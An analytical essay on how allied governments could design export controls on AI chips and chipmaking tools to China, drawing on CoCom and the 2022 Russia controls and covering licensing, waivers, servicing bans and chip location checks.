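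A lag of several years in AI chips produces a shorter lag in models. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed its first one. Developers with weaker chips can use more of them, smuggle or rent better ones, and adopt better algorithms. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest training run, China would reach today's American level in 6 to 22 months at the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites.

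Leading developers release stronger models every few months, so a lag of that length could span several releases. Its value depends on how the time is used. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Lind said that controls had gained some time, and asked whether the United States was using it to invest in its own research and skills. For people worried about AI itself, a few months would be enough to do some testing of models but probably not to agree on a treaty.

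The gap in how many copies of a model each side can run should last longer than the gap in capability. Once a Chinese developer matches an American model, it still needs chips to run it, and with a seventh of the compute it could run about a seventh as many copies. This constrains uses that need thousands of copies at once, such as automated research or large cyber operations. The embargo does little more than delay uses that need only a few copies, such as helping to design a pathogen, and leaks shorten that delay.

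## Which design features could keep compute controls coherent?

A leaky embargo is useful only while its members keep applying it. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), how well allied controls work depends on their membership, goals and targets, and mechanisms. The coalition on chipmaking tools has the right members, since American, Dutch and Japanese firms make most of the machines that Chinese firms can't. But the members disagree about its goals and have set up hardly any mechanisms. Most proposals for holding this coalition together concern mechanisms, and the coalition that formed against Russia in 2022 has tried several of them.

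### The test against Russia

American export controls took effect on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and the EU's took effect two days later. The controls came this quickly because officials had prepared them together over the winter. The United States exempted countries with substantially similar rules from its Foreign Direct Product Rule, and 37 countries soon qualified.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, allied governments had told Washington that their laws let them control little beyond weapons-related items on the multilateral lists. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) took the allies' response to the invasion as proof that they could change those laws. Kevin Wolf ran export administration at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and Emily Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. Both thought that a few months of daily coordination had also given officials personal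 contacts and ways of sharing information that would normally take years to build.

The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain later drew up a Common High Priority List, which contained 50 customs codes by 2024. Many of the codes covered parts that investigators had found in Russian weapons, and integrated circuits were in the top tier. Customs codes are cruder than the performance thresholds in the AI chip rules, but a bank clerk or customs officer can check them without knowing any electronics.

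At first the controls on Russia seemed to work very well. In June 2022 the Commerce Department said that world chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%. But the trade soon recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia imported $2.5 billion of semiconductor technology in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. In the first ten months of 2023, Russian imports of goods on the priority list were only about 10% below their pre-invasion level. Much of the trade ran through Hong Kong and mainland China. However, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers.

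Most of these were ordinary chips that distributors sell by the million, and a missile needs only a handful. AI developers need tens of thousands of expensive accelerators from a few companies, so their purchases should be easier to notice. The Russian case is good evidence that friendly governments can align their rules within days, but we can't infer much from it about how effectively such rules would stop AI chips from getting through.

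It also took a war in Europe to bring those governments together. Wolf and Weinstein concede that few problems are as clear as a "brutal invasion". Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, thinks that working together on Russia also built goodwill, which helped the Biden administration reach its 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan.

### A short list that expires

The simplest proposal is to control only items that advanced AI chips depend on and that only the members can make, such as immersion and EUV scanners, high-bandwidth memory and the accelerators themselves. Each entry would lapse after a few years unless the members renewed it. This would stop old entries from lingering as they did in CoCom, where an item kept its status whenever members disagreed about it.

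Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the American chip controls as a "high fence" around a "small yard". The list of controlled technologies still grew, and a former official from that administration told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." Lind and Mastanduno argue that a longer list costs allied firms more, takes more staff to enforce and gives members more reason to leave. Opponents of a short list reply that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, so almost any advanced import might help its armed forces. That describes Chinese policy reasonably well, but a list based on it would have no natural limit.

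Expiry dates can backfire when renewal must be unanimous, because the member that most wants to sell can block it. The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all the member governments renew them, and in January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until the others gave it assurances about energy supplies. In CoCom, by contrast, the strictest member could keep a control in place by refusing to change it.

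Members could tie each control's expiry to market conditions. The MATCH Act's main test for listing a tool is whether China or another country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. If members applied the same test to removals, a control would end when it no longer denied China anything. Chinese etching tools may be close to that point, while lithography is far from it. Chip thresholds need regular review because ordinary products improve until they cross a fixed limit. Even Nvidia now asks Congress and the administration to adapt the limits as technology advances, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

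### Rules that start on the same day

Members would agree on a text in private, publish it together and require licences from that day. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. By contrast, Chinese fabs had most of a year to stockpile machines before Japanese and Dutch rules followed the American ones in 2023.

The usual procedures make it hard to prepare new controls in secret. Japan's trade ministry normally invites public comments before it changes its control list, and a law has to pass a parliament. Wolf and Weinstein also want industry to help draft new controls so that they are clear and technically accurate, which makes secrecy harder. A government that already licenses a machine could stop approving exports while it drafts stricter rules. The Dutch government did something similar when it partly revoked one of ASML's licences at the end of 2023.

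The MATCH Act would instead give Chinese buyers a public deadline 150 days away, because Congress wants to leave time for diplomacy.

### Decisions that no single member can veto

Suppose that each member of a coalition objects to any given proposal one time in ten, and that members decide independently. Under a unanimity rule, 59% of proposals would pass in a group of five, 17% in a group of seventeen (CoCom's final size) and about 1% in a group the size of Wassenaar. If four votes out of five were enough, 92% would pass. Real governments do not object independently, since a proposal that costs Tokyo Electron sales will probably cost ASML sales too, but small groups and majority votes still make decisions easier.

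Majority voting might not make controls stricter. A majority could not make Dutch officials refuse a licence for a Dutch machine, so the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV scanners, could block controls on them under any voting rules. Washington would probably also object to majority voting, because its partners could outvote it on Nvidia's sales to China.

Wolf and Weinstein propose a new body without Russia, because Russia can block decisions in the existing ones. They do not propose a voting rule. Willing governments have already found a modest alternative, which is to add the same entry to their national lists without waiting for the rest. This worked for quantum computers without any vote.

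### Legal powers and staff

Most allied governments lack the legal authority to block exports of an unlisted item based on who is buying it or whether it will help to make advanced AI chips. Wolf and Weinstein would require each member to have the authority to control items outside the existing lists, and to restrict particular buyers and uses in named countries, including China.

One proposal is to start by controlling unlisted goods going to military users in countries under an arms embargo. Several allies already have such rules, and both the United States and the EU have embargoed arms to China since 1989. This would be a cautious start, because a commercial fab making AI chips might not count as a military user.

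Members would also have to hire more technical experts. Wolf and Weinstein say that the American system is short of resources but still has more staff per head of population than the allied ones. Even American officials lag far behind smugglers. Lind and Mastanduno cite some who think that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while exposing it may take years.

Few people openly oppose stronger enforcement, but governments have been slow to pay for it. Japan and Norway changed their laws and added staff after the Toshiba scandal, so allies can strengthen enforcement when they have a strong enough reason. Even with new powers, each government could still choose to approve a sale.

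### Shared licence data and a promise not to undercut

To prevent backfilling, a member that refused a sale would enter the buyer and the item in a shared database, and the other members would refuse the same sale for a fixed period or at least consult first.

If an EU member state has refused an export application in the past three years, any other member that receives an essentially identical one must consult it before deciding. The second member may still approve the sale, but it must then explain why. Wassenaar's weaker rule requires members only to give notice after approving such a sale. Moscow reportedly hoped to use other members' refusals to find customers, so sharing refusals makes sense only among governments that want the sales stopped.

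Even allies would find it hard to accept a strict promise not to undercut one another's refusals. American officials refuse nearly all applications for advanced fabs in China, so the promise would in effect bind everyone to American policy. Allies might agree if it covered only items on the common list and ended when those items came off the list.

Sharing information also raises worries about commercial secrecy. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials, and some CoCom members suspected Washington of delaying their exports to help American firms. Sharing the buyer's name and the machine model, but not the price, would reduce the risk but not remove it.

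### Paying firms that lose sales

The costs of the coalition's controls fall on a few companies, so governments could compensate them or guarantee orders from friendly buyers. American aid helped make the early CoCom embargo bearable, but nobody offers anything comparable now.

The highest estimate of the revenue ASML has at stake is $9 billion a year, IO+ reported in October 2026. ASML keeps roughly half of its revenue after production costs, so replacing the lost gross profit would take at most about $4.5 billion a year, and less once ASML sold some of the machines elsewhere. The Dutch government has shown that it will spend public money to satisfy ASML. In 2024 it committed €2.5 billion to housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, where the company had threatened to stop expanding. South Korea's memory firms would be harder to satisfy. The chairman of SK Hynix said that if the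 company gave up China, "We won't be able to recover."

The US grain embargo suggests that compensating exporters may not be enough to sustain controls. When President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, his administration took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support the price. Farmers still campaigned against the embargo, Argentina sold to the Soviets at a premium, and Reagan ended it 15 months later. Farmers cared about losing a market as well as a year's income. ASML makes a similar argument about losing the Chinese market to a local competitor, and compensation would not remove that concern.

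Wolf and Weinstein propose a cheaper benefit. Members would remove most export restrictions on commercial and defence trade with one another, which would save their firms time and paperwork and cost governments little. This would do most for firms that need American technology for products sold in friendly countries, and less for ASML, whose problem is its sales to China.

### Limits on Washington's own waivers

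American officials can't easily ask allies for restraint while selling exceptions to their own rules, as they did with Nvidia's H200. Newsday reported that a group of Democratic senators objected to the H200 sales because the chips could help China's armed forces and its cyberattacks.

The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, would limit this discretion. According to Faisal, it would both temporarily ban Blackwell sales and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. The ban is the stronger part. Congress has had a similar power to block large arms sales since the 1970s but has never stopped one with it. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three.

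The Act would not give allies a say. In CoCom, they could vote on American exceptions, although they rarely refused one. A weaker version of that check today would require Washington to notify its partners before approving a sale, and to accept that they may then license comparable sales. The White House would probably resist, since it has used chip sales in bargaining with Beijing.

### Freedom from extraterritorial rules

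Wolf and Weinstein would exempt member countries' exports from most American extraterritorial controls. Allied ministers could then tell their parliaments that their own officials decide on domestic firms' licences. Washington offered the exemption in its controls on Russia in 2022 and on chipmaking tools in December 2024.

An exemption is attractive only if the threat behind it is real. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background". Kilcrease attributes the same agreement to persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and a clear security justification. Both accounts could be right, since Dutch officials may have had their own security concerns but acted on them only under pressure.

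Lind and Mastanduno warn that Washington will be tempted to use its extraterritorial controls more and more, which would anger allies and encourage firms to design products without American parts. The December 2024 exemption had the opposite fault, because it excused partners from those controls without an agreed standard for their own. A better exemption would state what a partner must control and by when.

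### Servicing and spare parts

Sales controls don't affect machines that China already owns, but those machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk describes ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers who work full-time inside the fabs, calibrating tools and swapping parts. A coalition could require licences for that work, as well as for parts and software updates.

American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from China's advanced fabs in October 2022, but SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones the following year. This is evidence that fabs can keep running after some foreign engineers leave. It doesn't show what would happen if they all left, because SMIC still had help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose machines it could not easily do without.

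### Checking where chips are

Smugglers rely on nobody checking where a chip goes after its first sale. One remedy is to time the chip's response to a message. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is at most 100t kilometres of cable away. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

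Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is close to Singapore, but not that it is in China. To fool the check, a smuggler would have to extract the key and use it on a device near the server. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

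The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check. Newsroom America lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. Faisal describes location tracking or inventory monitoring in the version for the defence bill. The choice of method matters because Japanese and Norwegian officials relied on companies' own statements when they licensed the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales.

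On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of the roughly ten million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have made in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

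In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. This objection doesn't apply to every location check, since a check can be designed without the ability to switch a chip off. Foreign buyers may not believe that a check lacks this ability, though. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days before its statement over alleged security risks in the H20. An executive at an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the new American licensing rules put honest customers through another layer of checks, though he did not yet know whether they would slow business. He was willing to install the software if it got his customers approved.

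Location checks would also miss a Chinese company that rents a legally placed chip over the internet. The Commerce Department's remote-access rules of November 2026 deal with that problem separately, and Nvidia has asked Congress to write them into law.

### Does the coalition need a formal regime?

Wolf and Weinstein want a successor to CoCom for what they call techno-democracies. The allies would first record in a joint document what they had already agreed about Russia, then adopt a charter and a quick first set of controls. Wolf and Weinstein feared that informal cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and budgets. Wolf made the case again to senators in February 2023, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. A commentary from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, also calls for a new CoCom with effective enforcement.

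Lind and Mastanduno think Washington should resist creating a formal control regime. Most advanced economies now depend on both the United States and trade with China, and a formal regime would force them to choose, or appear to choose, between the two. South Korea might decline to join, and Washington would then have to threaten South Korean firms with sanctions. They add that a regime would tempt American officials to use controls for broader foreign policy goals. Wolf and Weinstein want the regime they propose to cover human rights abuses and supply chains, although they would introduce these aims gradually.

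Lind and Mastanduno disagree with Wolf and Weinstein less about how allied coordination should work than about how public it should be and how much it should cover. Lind and Mastanduno have the better argument on publicity and scope. CoCom had a weekly meeting, a common list and a veto, but no treaty, and some governments barely admitted that they belonged. Officials from a few supplier states could meet regularly on a narrow list today without announcing an alliance against China. Wolf and Weinstein are right that separate bilateral talks leave gaps, and the Western coordination over Russia that they wanted to lock in did weaken in 2025. But a charter might not have prevented that, because the main cause was a change in American policy.

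### A worked example: servicing immersion scanners

Chinese fabs probably run more than 300 of ASML's DUV scanners, and they use the immersion models to make the country's best chips. Suppose the coalition wanted to stop maintenance of those machines in advanced fabs.

A short list would name the immersion lithography models and the parts that wear out fastest, such as the lasers. The Dutch government already licenses parts and software for the models it controls, so it could tighten those licenses without a new law. It probably couldn't stop ASML's engineers from working on commercial chips, but the fabs could hire many of them anyway, and parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The entry for lasers could expire once a Chinese supplier such as RSLaser makes one that works as well.

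Fabs can stockpile parts during a notice period, so licensing requirements for parts should take effect without one. Any promise not to undercut allies' controls would also have to bind Japan. If Washington blocked sales of lasers from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, while Tokyo licensed sales of Gigaphoton's, fabs would switch to Gigaphoton. Fabs could still get copied parts from unauthorised firms. Voting rules would hardly matter, since only the American, Dutch and Japanese governments would have to agree.

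Compensating ASML for ending its servicing in China would cost little, since that work brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, about 2% to 3% of the company's expected sales in 2026. A legal order might be worth more to ASML than money. Lind and Mastanduno report that stopping maintenance would break its contracts, and a Dutch order would give it a better defence than an American request, though China could still punish it under its own decrees.

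Washington is in an unusually strong position to ask allies to stop their toolmakers servicing advanced Chinese fabs, because it already forbids its own toolmakers to do so. It would still need to exempt the South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China. If the Dutch adopted an equivalent rule, ASML would apply to The Hague for licences. Otherwise, under the softened MATCH Act, ASML would need permission from Washington.

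Location checks on scanners would add little, because the machines are too big and delicate to move secretly and ASML knows where it installed each one. Officials need to know which chips a fab makes with them. ASML's engineers can often see that, but a total ban on servicing would send them away, so licensing would work better. Officials could refuse parts and labour for advanced fabs and approve them for older plants on condition that ASML reports on how the machines are used. ASML would dislike spying on its customers, and the customers might refuse to allow it. CoCom's members faced the same refusal in the 1970s, when China would not give a foreign technician free access to a computer centre.

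### Which features have the best evidence?

| Rank | Feature | Strongest evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same-day start | China's tool imports rose 72% just before Japan's rules began | Totals include older machines |
| 2 | Exemption for states that comply | 37 countries qualified in 2022 | Rules matched only in part, and a threat stood behind the offer |
| 3 | Short list | CoCom's allies resisted American additions but mostly kept to the common list | Nobody has tried expiry tied to Chinese production |
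| 4 | Legal powers and staff | Japan and Norway tightened enforcement after 1987 | A government may not use its powers |
| 5 | No undercutting | Backfilling followed when only Washington named buyers | CoCom's members shared a closer enemy |
| 6 | Servicing and parts | Technical dependence on ASML | No complete cut-off has happened |
| 7 | Limits on American waivers | Other CoCom requests rose and fell with American ones | Détente could explain both |
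| 8 | Chip location checks | Physics, and 100,000 chips already monitored | No test against determined smugglers |
| 9 | No single veto | Russia's obstruction at Wassenaar | Shows harm from a hostile member, not gains from majority voting |
| 10 | Compensation | Early American aid to CoCom's members | Confounded by the Soviet threat, and failed with American farmers |

The order reflects how well each feature has been tested, but an untested one could matter more. Location checks, for example, could reduce smuggling far more than starting controls on the same day could reduce stockpiling.

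Some of the features conflict. New powers over unlisted goods would let governments catch purchases that a short list misses, but they would also make it easier to keep extending controls to more trade. Strict limits on American waivers would reassure the Dutch but alarm South Korea, whose plants in China depend on those waivers. The members could write South Korea's exemption into the common rules, where all of them could see it, instead of leaving it to yearly American approvals.

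A harder conflict is that starting controls on the same day requires allied governments to negotiate in private, while new legal powers and compensation need public votes. The governments would probably have to pass the powers first, in general terms that do not name China, and leave the list of machines for later.
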